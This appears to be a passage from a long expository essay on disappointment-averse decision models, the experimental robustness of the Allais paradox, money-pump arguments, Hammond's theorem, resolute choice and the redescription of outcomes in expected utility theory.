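The mean of a set of numbers is the point that minimises the average squared distance to them. Multiplying the squared distance by 1 + b for every number below the point moves this point down to what statisticians call an expectile. There, the expected gain equals 1 + b times the expected shortfall, which is the balance described above. Gul's value is therefore an expectile of the payouts' utilities, or of the payouts themselves if utility is linear.

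One can also read it as a weighted mean in which each disappointing outcome counts 1 + b times. For the first pair's risky option with b = 2, the losing ticket counts three times, so the mean is (0.03 × 0 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2)/1.02, which is again 0.990.

Bellini and colleagues use this link to derive Gul's theory from new axioms. Gul stated the theory for sums of money, and none of his axioms described disappointment directly. The new axioms apply to outcomes of any kind, and the central one concerns hedging. Suppose that X and Y are equally good, and that W disappoints in the same circumstances as X. Averaging W with X gives no protection against disappointment, while averaging W with Y might, so the agent must like the average with Y at least as much. This axiom, together with more standard conditions, yields Gul's model.

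Gul's value is provably a worst case, equal to the lowest expected utility the lottery could have if an adversary could multiply the odds of any one event by 1 + b. With b = 2, the adversary turns an even chance of losing into a 75% chance, so a coin toss for a prize of 1 is worth 0.25. An agent that behaves as if it were disappointment-averse may therefore be guarding against wrong probabilities, and its choices between lotteries alone would not show whether it is doing that or is averse to disappointment.

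Another theorem concerns a learner that repeatedly samples the same random reward and adjusts its estimate of the reward's value after each sample. If the learner weights bad surprises 1 + b times as heavily as good ones, and the step size of its adjustments shrinks at a suitable rate, its estimate converges to Gul's value.

### Comparing each result with all the others

In Delquié and Cillo's *Disappointment without prior expectation* (2006), an agent may be disappointed by comparison with any outcome it could have had but didn't get, rather than with a single expected level. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007) uses the whole distribution of expected outcomes as the reference point. Someone who receives $50 from a gamble between $0 and $100 feels both a gain compared with $0 and a loss compared with $100.

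In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the reference point is what the person recently expected, which may differ from the lottery they then choose. Suppose someone faces an even chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If they had expected to pay nothing, the premium counts as a loss, and the model predicts that they refuse the insurance. If they had expected to pay the $55, paying it does not disappoint them, while going uninsured gives them an even chance of ending up $45 worse off or $55 better off than they expected. If losses count twice as much as equal gains, they buy the insurance.

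When people commit to a choice long before the result, the chosen lottery has time to become the expectation. In this case, Masatlioglu and Raymond point out, Kőszegi and Rabin's formula is one that Delquié and Cillo had found independently. If gains count once and losses λ times, it reduces to

V = E[u] − (λ − 1)G

where G adds up, over every pair of different outcomes, the gap between their utilities times both of their probabilities. For a lottery with two outcomes, G is the same as the expected shortfall S, so this agent behaves exactly like the simplified Loomes and Sugden agent with k = λ − 1. With three outcomes they differ. The first Allais pair's risky option has a G of 0.0279, against an S of 0.019, and the agent makes both Allais choices if λ is between about 1.36 and 1.99.

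The models differ more in how they value mixtures of lotteries. Loomes and Sugden's agent with k = 0.8, Gul's with b = 4/3 and Kőszegi and Rabin's with λ = 1.8 all value an even chance of winning 1 at 0.3. But a coin toss between that gamble and a sure 0.3 is worth 0.28 to Loomes and Sugden's agent, 0.3 to Gul's and 0.25 to Kőszegi and Rabin's. Masatlioglu and Raymond prove that a Kőszegi and Rabin agent with λ above 1 never prefers a mixture of two equally good lotteries to the lotteries themselves. Loomes and Sugden's agent sometimes does. With k = 0.8, it values a 60% chance of 1 and a 50% chance of 1.36 at 0.408 each, but a coin toss between them at about 0.410.

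| Model | Reference point | Stochastic dominance | A mixture of two equally good lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell; Loomes and Sugden (simplified) | The lottery's average, in money or basic utility | Holds if k is between 0 and 1 | Can be better or worse |
| Gul | The lottery's own value | Always holds | Equally good |
| Delquié and Cillo; Kőszegi and Rabin (losses count λ times) | Every outcome the lottery could give | Holds if λ is between 0 and 2 | Never better if λ is above 1 |

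Masatlioglu and Raymond also prove that no two rows of the table overlap except where the agent maximises expected utility. But many experiments use only two-outcome lotteries, which cannot distinguish the first row from the last.

### Testing the reference point on people

Disappointment is easy to confuse with regret, in which people compare their result with what a different choice would have given them. Most experiments on violations of expected utility theory were not designed to detect either, so Loomes and Sugden ran one to test for both and compare their importance (*Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, 1987).

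Some evidence suggests that past expectations matter. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study by Thierry Post and colleagues of the game show *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants own a suitcase with an unknown prize, gradually learn what is not in it, and receive offers to sell it. Contestants turned down better offers after bad news in the last few rounds, as if still comparing them with what they had hoped for. An agent whose reference point depends only on the lottery in front of it would have ignored the earlier news. Kőszegi and Rabin also cite an experiment in which people who won $5 from a lottery that could have paid $9 had both positive and negative feelings. They call this evidence suggestive, and it fits any model in which missing a prize feels bad.

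Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt tested the models quantitatively by reanalysing experiments on 40 French students, who chose between gambles over money, and 51 Spanish students, who chose between medical treatments that gave different numbers of years to live. They first found outcomes evenly spaced in utility. If someone is indifferent between two gambles, and is still indifferent after both have changed by one step, the two steps must be equally valuable, whatever the person's b. They then measured b at several probabilities of the better outcome. For example, b is 2 if a person is indifferent between an outcome halfway up the utility scale and a gamble with a 75% chance of the top outcome and a 25% chance of the bottom one. In Gul's model, b should be the same at every probability.

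Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt rejected a constant b for years of life, gains of money and losses. For years of life, 4% of the students were disappointment-averse when the chance of the better outcome was 10%, 75% when it was 50%, and 91% when it was 90%. The share also rose from 37.5% to 97.5% for gains of money and from 5% to 72.5% for losses. People seemed to like long shots and dislike small risks of missing a likely prize.

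That result also counts against most of the other models. In Bell's formula, disappointment either lowers the value of every chance of winning or raises them all. In Delquié and Cillo's, the adjustment is the same for a 10% chance as for a 90% chance. Of the models that Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt considered, only the 1986 model fitted, because its curved D makes long shots attractive and near-certainties unattractive. The simplified version with a constant k does not fit, since it has the same form as Bell's for these gambles.

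The evidence therefore favours the original Loomes and Sugden model, but it is limited. The samples were small, nobody played for real money in the questions about losses or years of life, and Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt designed their method for Gul's model. They could not measure D itself and warned against drawing strong conclusions.

The results of direct tests of betweenness are just as unsettled. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt report that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho found systematic violations in 1994. But when Camerer and Ho allowed for random errors in people's choices, Gul's model fitted their data about as well as prospect theory, the leading descriptive theory of choice under risk. Pavlo Blavatskyy later argued that random error could explain most of the violations found by then.

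### How robust are the Allais choices?

All of these models were meant to explain the Allais choices, so they have less to explain if people do not reliably make those choices. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the effect fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters state the overall probabilities instead of describing the gamble in stages.

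In Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller's 2012 experiments, which Blavatskyy and colleagues include, people made the Allais choices less often when the prizes were small and real than when they were large and hypothetical. In a representative Dutch sample, 34% made the Allais choices when the top prize was several million hypothetical dollars, and 16% made the reverse choices, taking the risk in the first pair and playing safe in the second. With a real top prize worth about $28, the figures were 19% and 7%. Among students in the laboratory, 7% made the Allais choices for small real prizes.

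In Allais's first pair, giving up the sure million moves ten tickets in 100 to the top prize and only one to nothing. When experimenters split the tickets more evenly, the reverse choices often outnumber the Allais ones. In a 2016 experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, which moved 20 tickets in 100 up and 25 down, 56% of people made the reverse choices and 3% made the Allais ones.

The straight-line models cannot produce the reverse choices if the agent dislikes disappointment. Let q be the probability of the shared tickets, r the probability of nothing in the first pair's risky option, and m the utility of the middle prize. In the simplified Loomes and Sugden model, whenever the risky option has the higher expected basic utility, taking the risk adds qrm more expected shortfall in the first pair than in the second. For the original gambles, that is 0.89 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0089. So an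 agent that accepts the risk in the first pair must also accept it in the second. For Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, the difference is 2qrm, and similar algebra rules out the reverse choices for Gul's agent with any positive b.

In the related effect with smaller sums, people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This effect raises a different problem, because a noisy expected-utility maximiser can seem to show it. Dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so if the noise stays the same, choices in the second pair will be closer to 50-50. With normally distributed noise, someone who takes the safer option 80% of the time in the first pair would take it only about 58% of the time in the second.

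To avoid this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 people online to value the gambles instead of choosing between them. They found no evidence of a systematic preference behind the common ratio effect.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise is a problem for valuations too, because under some of the same assumptions about noise, almost any average valuation is compatible with expected utility. They propose a stricter test of choices, which counts the effect only if more than half of people take the safer option in the first pair and more than half take the riskier one in the second. Noise that only pulls choices towards an even split cannot turn a majority for one option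 into a majority for the other. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% pass this test and 7% show the reverse. But when they applied it to McGranaghan and colleagues' data, which cover a wider range of gambles, each pattern appeared in 10% of cases. They accept that earlier researchers had mostly looked at the kinds of gamble where the effect is strongest.

McGranaghan and colleagues have since tested both effects together. In an abstract for a talk at Caltech, they reported a small but significant preference of the kind behind the $3,000 example, and a systematic preference for the reverse of the original Allais choices. Together, these results imply that people prefer mixtures, which contradicts both Gul's model and Kőszegi and Rabin's model with λ above 1. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), they conclude that no prominent model explains their results, and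 propose a new one based on "upside potential".

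## Can a disappointment-averse agent be led into losses by a sequence of choices?

A disappointment-averse agent can be led into losses, depending on how it plans ahead and what it measures disappointment against once part of the uncertainty is resolved. Suppose the ticket in the first Allais pair is drawn in two steps. The agent has an 89% chance of getting $1 million straight away. Otherwise, it chooses between a sure $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. The basic utilities are still 0, 1 and 1.2, and k is 0.8.

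Before the draw, the agent can plan what to do if the choice arrives. If it plans to take the sure option, it is certain to get 1. If it plans to take the gamble, it faces the same chances as the risky option of the first Allais pair, which is worth 0.9948, so the agent plans to take the sure option.

Now suppose that the choice arrives and the agent forms its expectations afresh. The gamble has an expected basic utility of 1.2 × 10/11 = 1.0909 and an expected shortfall of 1.0909 × 1/11 = 0.0992, so its value is

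1.0909 − 0.8 × 0.0992 = 1.0116

The sure option is still worth 1, so the agent now prefers the gamble, even though it has known the gamble's prizes and odds from the start.

The agent changes its mind because of the 89 tickets. Before the draw, planning on the gamble adds 0.01 to the expected basic utility. But disappointment subtracts 0.0081 for the losing ticket and another 0.0071 for the 89 tickets, because $1 million falls slightly short of an expectation of 1.01. Once the 89 tickets are out of the draw, only the losing ticket can disappoint the agent, and that is not enough to make it reject the gamble.

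### How a trader can exploit the change of mind

Suppose the agent starts with the gamble, which it will get if it does not draw one of the 89 tickets. Before the draw, a trader offers to replace the gamble with the sure option for 0.002, a five-hundredth of what the first million is worth. A naive agent, which ignores future changes in its own preferences, compares 0.998 with 0.9948 and accepts. If the agent reaches the later choice, the trader offers the gamble back for another 0.002. The agent compares 1.0076 with 0.998 and accepts again.

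| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing both swaps | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Accepting both swaps | 0.998 | 1.196 | −0.004 |

The agent ends up worse off on every ticket, and the trader makes a profit without taking any risk. The trader could have charged up to 0.0052 for the first swap and up to 0.0116 for the second.

The agent's losses are limited. A trader can lead an agent with circular preferences through the same cycle of trades repeatedly, but a disappointment-averse agent changes its mind only when the draw removes the 89 tickets, so the trader needs a new lottery for each round. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, adds that competition between traders would push their takings towards zero, and that a victim who notices the trick can break off the deal. These limits reduce the loss, but the agent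 has still followed a dominated strategy.

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It knows it would swap back, so it refuses the first offer. But it can still lose money in a different sequence. Suppose it starts with the sure option and knows the trader will let it switch to the gamble for free if the choice arrives. It predicts that it will switch, so its position is worth only 0.9948. The trader then offers to withdraw the later option for 0.002. The agent accepts, because a certain 0.998 is better than 0.9948. Refusing both offers would have given it 1 on every ticket.

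*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses this pump against agents that violate independence. Some pumps against agents with foresight assume that the agent still trusts its own rationality after making a mistake. Gustafsson's pump doesn't need this assumption because the agent's first rational move is to pay, which ends the sequence.

A resolute agent plans to take the sure option and sticks to the plan when the gamble becomes tempting. It has no reason to pay the trader to remove the gamble, so it gets its full 1. If it starts with the gamble, it may pay 0.002 for the sure option, which it wants, but it will not then pay to swap back.

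### Can the agent escape if its k is different?

The two-step draw leads agents with a k between about 0.53 and 0.92 into losses. An agent with a k between 0.92 and 0.99 still makes the Allais choices, but it finds the later gamble too disappointing and keeps to its plan. A draw in which the 89 tickets pay nothing leads this agent into losses instead. Before that draw, it plans to take the gamble, as in the second Allais pair, but when the choice arrives, it prefers the sure million. Yudkowsky's money pump with the switch and the two pennies has this form.

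In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) gives a version that works whatever the agent thinks of the later gamble. A fair coin decides which Allais pair the agent will face. On heads it holds the risky option from the first pair, and on tails it holds the safer option from the second. Once the coin has landed, the agent would pay 0.001 to swap the option it holds for the other one in that pair. Before the toss, the original options give it an overall 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Swapping leaves these chances unchanged but reduces every payoff by 0.001.

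To conclude from this that the agent loses by its own standards, Gustafsson needs a weak dominance principle. The agent must prefer lottery A to lottery B if every outcome of B can be matched with a better and equally likely outcome of A. Defenders of the Allais choices can accept this principle, and so can a disappointment-averse agent with k of at most 1. In his 2022 book, Gustafsson adds an offer before the toss, which a sophisticated agent accepts, paying a smaller sum to avoid both swaps.

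### Three rules for the reference point

So far the agent has reset its expectations at the later choice. The 1986 formula assigns values to single lotteries, so it needs an extra rule to cover choices made partway through one. Resetting is one such rule, and two others are possible.

| Reference point at the later choice | Sure option | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to what the remaining option leads the agent to expect | 1 | 1.0116 | Gamble |
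| Frozen at what the original plan led it to expect | 1 | 1.018 | Gamble |
| Recomputed over the whole plan, including the 89 tickets | 1 | 0.9948 | Sure option |

Under the frozen rule, the agent still measures results against 1, the amount it expected when it planned to take the sure option. Losing the gamble then falls short by 1 instead of 1.0909, so the gamble is even more attractive than under the reset rule.

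An agent that keeps its old expectations can still want to change its plan. If it already expects 1, it would want to switch to the risky plan even before the draw, because against that reference point the risky plan is worth 1.01 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 1.002. The risky plan looked worse at the start only because adopting it would have raised the agent's expectations to 1.01. Once the agent expects 1, it can switch to the gamble without having counted on it, so it would abandon the safe plan. An agent that expects 1.01 also prefers the gamble when the choice arrives, so it would carry out the risky plan. If the frozen agent can predict its own behaviour, it can therefore rely on itself to carry out only the risky plan, which it liked less at the start.

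Under the whole-plan rule, the agent values complete plans, including the 89 tickets, at the later choice just as it did at the start. It never changes its mind, so neither of the trader's schemes works.

The whole-plan rule requires the agent to let the 89 tickets affect its reference point and also to count the slight disappointment they would have brought if one of them had come up. Suppose the agent leaves out the second step. It uses a reference point of 1.01 for the gamble and 1 for the sure option, but averages only over the outcomes that are still possible. The gamble is then worth 1.0909 − 0.8 × 1.01/11 = 1.017, and the agent switches away from the sure option.

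### Loomes and Sugden's defence

Loomes and Sugden defended the Allais choices as dynamically consistent, but in the two-step draw they are consistent only under the whole-plan rule. An agent that resets or freezes its reference point makes a plan and then wants to depart from it.

Loomes and Sugden also applied their defence to the isolation effect, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had reported in 1979. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, people have a 75% chance of ending up with nothing and a 25% chance of going on to a second stage, where they can have either a sure $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. They have to choose before the first stage begins, and most take the sure $3,000. Over both stages, the options are a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and most people prefer the 20% chance of $4,000 when offered those gambles directly. In the two-stage version, they seem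 to consider the second stage in isolation.

Disappointment can explain this if it comes in stages. Take an agent with k = 0.6 and with basic utility equal to the number of dollars. In the one-stage version, the chance of $4,000 is worth 416 and the chance of $3,000 is worth 412.5, so the agent takes the chance of $4,000. In the two-stage version, suppose the agent can be disappointed by the first stage and then forms a new expectation for the second. The plan to take the sure $3,000 has no risk in the second stage, so it is still worth 412.5. If the agent plans to take the 80% chance, it expects 800. Its expected shortfall is 0.75 × 800 = 600 in the first stage and 0.25 × 0.2 × 3,200 = 160 in the second, so the plan is worth 800 − 0.6 × 760 = 344. The agent therefore plans to take the sure $3,000, and it still prefers this if it reaches the second stage, because the 80% chance is then worth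 only 2,816.

This agent shows the isolation effect and carries out its plan. But staged disappointment does not make it consistent in the Allais draw. With k = 0.8, the risky plan in that draw is worth 0.9942 at the start, and an agent that resets its expectations still values the gamble at 1.0116 when it has to choose. To be consistent in both problems, the agent must feel disappointment stage by stage and judge every later choice as part of the whole plan. Loomes and Sugden's defence therefore depends on the whole-plan rule in either version of the model.

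### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond proved a general result behind these examples. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derives independence from assumptions about how an agent behaves in decision trees. Authors divide the assumptions up differently. Etchart-Vincent's version has three, in addition to complete, transitive and continuous preferences:

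- Reduction: the agent treats a lottery that takes place in stages as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances.
- Dynamic consistency: at each later choice, the agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start.
- Consequentialism: what the agent chooses at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. (This is not the ethical theory of the same name.)

Consequentialism, dynamic consistency and reduction together imply independence. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y when choosing only between them. Now give it a decision tree in which it gets Z with some probability and otherwise chooses between X and Y. Consequentialism implies that it will choose X if the choice arrives, because Z is no longer possible. Dynamic consistency then implies that it planned to choose X. By reduction, this plan is equivalent to a lottery between X and Z, so the agent prefers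 that lottery to the same lottery with Y in place of X. This holds for any Z and any probability, as independence requires.

A disappointment-averse agent must therefore give up at least one of the three assumptions. The naive and sophisticated agents both give up dynamic consistency, since neither carries out the plan it liked best at the start. The whole-plan agent gives up consequentialism.

An agent that gives up reduction can also avoid changing its mind. It works backwards through the tree and replaces each later choice with the value of its best option. In the Allais draw, it would choose the gamble at the later choice, so it treats reaching that choice as a prize worth 1.0116. The first step is then a lottery with an 89% chance of 1 and an 11% chance of 1.0116, which it values at 1.0004. The agent plans to take the gamble, and does. But it values the same tickets at 0.9948 when they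 are drawn in one step, so it would pay 0.002 to have the draw split in two. If only the prizes matter, it then ends up 0.002 worse off whichever ticket is drawn, this time through a single purchase.

Hammond's theorem also assumes that the agent has a rule for every possible finite tree. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, lists this assumption in an AI-written summary of Hammond's paper, and Hammond called the summary very good. The proof needs the assumption to construct a tree that exposes an agent that breaks independence. Such an agent may never face a tree like this, or may face one only when little is at stake.

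### Risks that the agent has already borne

Mark Machina rejected consequentialism in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), arguing that it tacitly assumes independence. If an agent cares about how the parts of a lottery combine, it has no reason to stop caring when one part is over. A risk that the agent has run is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", but it is still relevant.

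Machina's best-known example is a mother with one gift and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to one of them. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother still prefers a coin toss to giving the gift to Abigail, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, because he has had his chance. Her preferences violate independence, but she carries out her plan and nobody can exploit her.

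Segal's *Dynamic consistency and reference points* (1997) shows that such an agent can have a proper set of preferences at every point in the tree. These preferences can satisfy both reduction and dynamic consistency without ever becoming expected-utility preferences, and Segal connects them to models with reference points.

The mother's refusal is easier to defend than the whole-plan agent's. Benjamin really had a chance and lost, which makes the result fair. In the Allais draw, the agent has missed the 89 tickets but can still have the $1 million they would have paid, so it has nothing to be disappointed about. It turns down the gamble because of a disappointment it would have felt if one of those tickets had come up. If the agent breaks independence only because it dislikes disappointment, it is hard to see why that disappointment should still count.

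Faruk Gul and Outi Lantto developed an objection along these lines in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (1990). They accept that a past risk may matter if it has changed what the agent can get. But if the option the agent judged best at the start is still available, and the agent has gained no new options, they argue that it has no reason for disappointment or elation and should still be willing to choose that option. They call this requirement weak consequentialism.

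The whole-plan agent with k = 0.8 violates it. This agent values a sure 0.3 and an even chance of winning 1 equally, but values a coin toss between them at 0.28. Suppose it can take the sure 0.3 now or toss a coin. Tails gives it the even chance, and heads lets it choose between the even chance and the sure 0.3. If it tosses and gets heads, it must refuse the sure 0.3, even though no option it had at the start was better, because taking it would make the whole plan worth 0.28 instead of 0.3.

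Gul and Lantto prove that weak consequentialism is equivalent to betweenness, provided that the agent is dynamically consistent, has continuous preferences and respects stochastic dominance. Gul's own model satisfies betweenness, so his agent can carry out its plans without such odd behaviour. The two-step Allais draw doesn't lead it into a loss either, even if it resets its expectations. The 89 tickets pay the same as the sure option, and betweenness means that mixing the gamble with the sure option cannot change which is better. With b = 2, the gamble is worth 0.923 on its own and 0.990 as part of the plan, both less than the sure option's value of 1.

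But Gul's agent still violates independence, so a different decision tree can lead it into a loss. If the 89 tickets pay nothing, it values the risky plan at 0.0429 and the safe plan at 0.0396, so it first prefers the risky plan. When it reaches the choice, it prefers the sure million. To avoid losing money by switching, it too must give up either consequentialism or reduction.

### Resolute choice

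The idea of a resolute agent comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, who set it out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He treats the agent at the start and the agent at the later choice as two selves that can cooperate. Etchart-Vincent explains that McClennen considers resolution feasible if both selves can expect to gain from it.

The trader's offer to remove the gamble meets that condition. An agent that cannot trust itself pays 0.002 and is certain to get 0.998, while one that can trust itself is certain to get 1, which is better for both selves. Without the trader, the later self gains nothing by cooperating, because resolution gives it only 1 when it could have had a gamble that it values at 1.0116.

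Etchart-Vincent judges resolute choice to be a better standard of rationality than sophisticated choice, but harder to carry out. The agent has to compare complete plans instead of working backwards through the tree one choice at a time, and a tree with 20 separate two-way choices can have over a million plans. In the few experiments she reviews, people tended to follow consequentialism and violate dynamic consistency.

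Gustafsson rejects resolute choice because the agent faces a dilemma at the later choice. If it still prefers the gamble, taking the sure option means acting against its own preference. It may have had a good reason to adopt the plan at the start, when the alternative was to pay the trader, but that reason has gone now that the alternative is a gamble it likes better.

If instead the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, it escapes the trader only by giving up the preferences it was meant to defend. Gustafsson adds that changing one's preferences, or binding oneself to a plan, is an option that the original tree does not contain. One can add this option to the tree and attach a cost. If the cost is 0.01, a binding plan to take the sure option is worth 0.99, which is less than the 0.9948 the agent gets by doing nothing. The trader's offer at 0.002 is then again the agent's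 best option.

A third possibility is that the agent cares about keeping to its plan, or about not being money-pumped. Gustafsson calls this irrational because the lost opportunity is already a sunk cost by the time of the later choice. He admits that this criticism goes beyond the usual formal approach to decision theory, which does not restrict what an agent may care about.

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by an author whom commenters call Ihor, defends resolute choice. Ihor points out that under Hammond's theorem, independence is sufficient for avoiding exploitation but not necessary. An agent can avoid exploitation just by carrying out its plans, which it can do by giving up consequentialism. Ihor originally made the same claim for sophisticated choice, but added a note conceding the point after Thornley replied that sophisticated agents can still pay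 for something they could have kept for free.

Thornley also raised Gustafsson's dilemma. Ihor answered with an example from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters. The example is an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Its preferences are about its whole trajectory and stay the same throughout, so it can follow its plan without acting against them or changing them. The dilemma arises only if one assumes that the agent's real preferences are about what can still happen.

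Several commenters doubted that Ihor's example violates independence. One argued that an agent which maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth would make the same choices, and that agent satisfies independence. Ihor replied that the two agents choose differently when gains add up instead of multiplying. Another commenter pointed out that expected-utility maximisers also stick to their plans. To support the argument, Ihor would need a case in which the agent follows its plan even though it would deviate if it judged the later choice on its own.

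The disappointment-averse agent with the whole-plan rule provides such a case. To this agent, the gamble is worth more than the sure option on its own but less as part of the plan. The agent also avoids both sides of Gustafsson's dilemma, because it ranks complete plans in the same way throughout. That does not answer his question of why an agent should care, at the later choice, about something that can no longer happen. The same commenter put this in terms of money, arguing that giving up consequentialism is an odd way to avoid losses because the agent passes over an option that would suit it better in its present circumstances. The dispute is thus about whether "worse by the agent's own standards" means worse from the start of the tree or from where the agent now stands.

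### Paying not to know

A sophisticated agent may also pay to avoid free information. In the two-step Allais draw, if it chooses between the sure option and the gamble before learning whether one of the 89 tickets has come up, it takes the sure option, and its position is worth 1. If it learns the result first, it will take the gamble whenever the choice arises, so its position is worth only 0.9948. It would therefore pay up to 0.0052 not to hear the result before it chooses. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay to avoid information, since it can ignore what it learns. Etchart-Vincent lists aversion to free information, which Peter Wakker and Edward Schlee studied, among the standard objections to theories without the independence axiom.

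Gul's agent has the same problem if the 89 tickets pay nothing. With b = 2, its position is worth 0.0429 if it must choose before learning whether it got one of those tickets, and 0.0396 if it learns this first.

It can also dislike information that it has no use for, because learning a result in stages can expose it to disappointment more than once. Suppose that Gul's agent wins 1 if two coins both land heads, and that it values a lottery one stage at a time. With b = 2, a 25% chance of winning is worth 0.1 to the agent if it learns only the final result. If it watches the coins one at a time, a first head leaves it with an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.25. Before the first toss, it has an even chance of reaching that position, so the lottery is worth only a quarter of 0.25, or 0.0625.

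This is true in general for Gul's model, and the worst-case reading of his formula explains why. If the result comes in stages, the imagined adversary can worsen the odds at every stage, which can do at least as much harm as worsening them once.

The effect grows quickly with the number of stages. Suppose the agent wins a series of coin tosses if heads gets a certain number ahead before tails does. The chance of winning is always 50%, and with b = 2 the agent values the series at 0.25 if it hears only who won. If it follows every toss, it values the series as if each toss had a 75% chance of tails. The series is then worth 0.1 when the winner must be two ahead, 0.036 for three ahead, and 0.004 for five ahead. The agent would give up most of the 0.25 to have someone else watch the tosses and report only the winner.

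## Is disappointment a breach of expected utility or part of the outcome?

Expected utility theory leaves open what counts as an outcome. The calculations so far counted only the prizes, so winning nothing was the same outcome in every Allais gamble. But winning nothing after a 99% chance of at least a million feels worse than winning nothing when a win was unlikely. If these are two different outcomes, an agent can give them different utilities, and the Allais choices need not violate independence.

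Thornley made this argument in 2026, in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*. He accepts that the Allais choices can be rational for someone who would feel extra disappointed at getting nothing when the chance of that was only 1%. But getting nothing and feeling extra disappointed is a different outcome from just getting nothing, so he thinks the choices do not violate independence. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, trace this move to Howard Raiffa, who described it in 1968 without endorsing it.

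### The Allais table with the outcomes split

Keep the earlier utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million, and suppose that drawing the losing ticket in the first pair is worse than ordinary nothing by an amount d. The Allais choices then require

1 > 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 − 0.01d, which means that d is above 1

0.10 × 1.2 > 0.11 × 1, which is true whatever d is

An expected-utility maximiser can therefore make both choices, provided that missing the near-certain million hurts by more than the million is worth.

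Baccelli and Mongin object that such splits are incomplete, because they relabel one losing ticket and ignore the feelings the other tickets would cause. Loomes and Sugden's model fills this gap by attaching a shortfall to every outcome. With k = 0.8, the split outcomes have the following utilities.

| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
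| First pair, risky option | 0.992 | 1.2 | −0.808 | 0.9948 |
| Second pair, safer option | −0.088 | 1 | 1 | 0.0317 |
| Second pair, riskier option | −0.096 | 1.2 | −0.096 | 0.0336 |

The averages are the same values the model gave before, because Loomes and Sugden's formula was already a probability-weighted average of u(x) + D(u(x) − U). If we treat that sum as the utility of "getting x after expecting U", the formula is an expected utility.

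The contradiction disappears because the 89 tickets are no longer worth the same under both options in either pair. In the first pair they are worth 1 under one option and 0.992 under the other, and in the second pair they are worth −0.088 and −0.096. Independence requires an agent to ignore only the tickets that are worth the same under both options, and no tickets here meet that condition.

Splitting outcomes conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes that the agent can rank every lottery over the outcomes. One such lottery gives "nothing after expecting 1.01" for certain, which is impossible because an agent that is certain to get nothing expects nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Desirability* that the philosopher John Broome, who defended splitting outcomes in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, acknowledged a similar difficulty for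 Savage's theory. One can still describe the disappointed agent as maximising expected utility over split outcomes, but the theorem no longer derives that description from the agent's preferences.

### Does independence still rule anything out?

Ihor replied to Thornley that splitting outcomes this way protects independence by making it unfalsifiable. He distinguishes two versions of the axiom. In the abstract version, an outcome can include the agent's feelings, the history of the decision and how chance settled it. No behaviour can violate this version, so Ihor considers it useless as a standard of rationality. He directs his criticism at the applied version, in which outcomes are tangible things such as money or years of life, and the Allais choices violate the axiom.

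Amos Tversky had made the same complaint in 1975, and the reverse of the Allais choices, risky first and then safe, shows why it has force. Suppose $5 million has a utility of 1.05, and an agent enjoys losing against the odds so much that winning nothing in the first pair is worth 0.6. The risky option is then worth 0.89 + 0.105 + 0.006 = 1.001, slightly more than the sure million. In the second pair, the chance of $1 million is worth 0.11, more than the 0.105 for the chance of $5 million. If we can choose how much the agent likes or dislikes losing against the odds, we can make any combination of choices in the two pairs maximise expected utility.

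Transitivity is just as easy to protect. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice can deny that his preferences are circular. He explains that staying at home makes him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. Treating these as two different ways of staying at home gives him four options instead of three, and he can rank the four consistently.

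### Broome's limit

Broome treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is not rational for Maurice to care which trip he turned down, he has only three options and his preferences are circular. Broome also considers counting the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes but requiring Maurice to be indifferent between them, which has the same effect.

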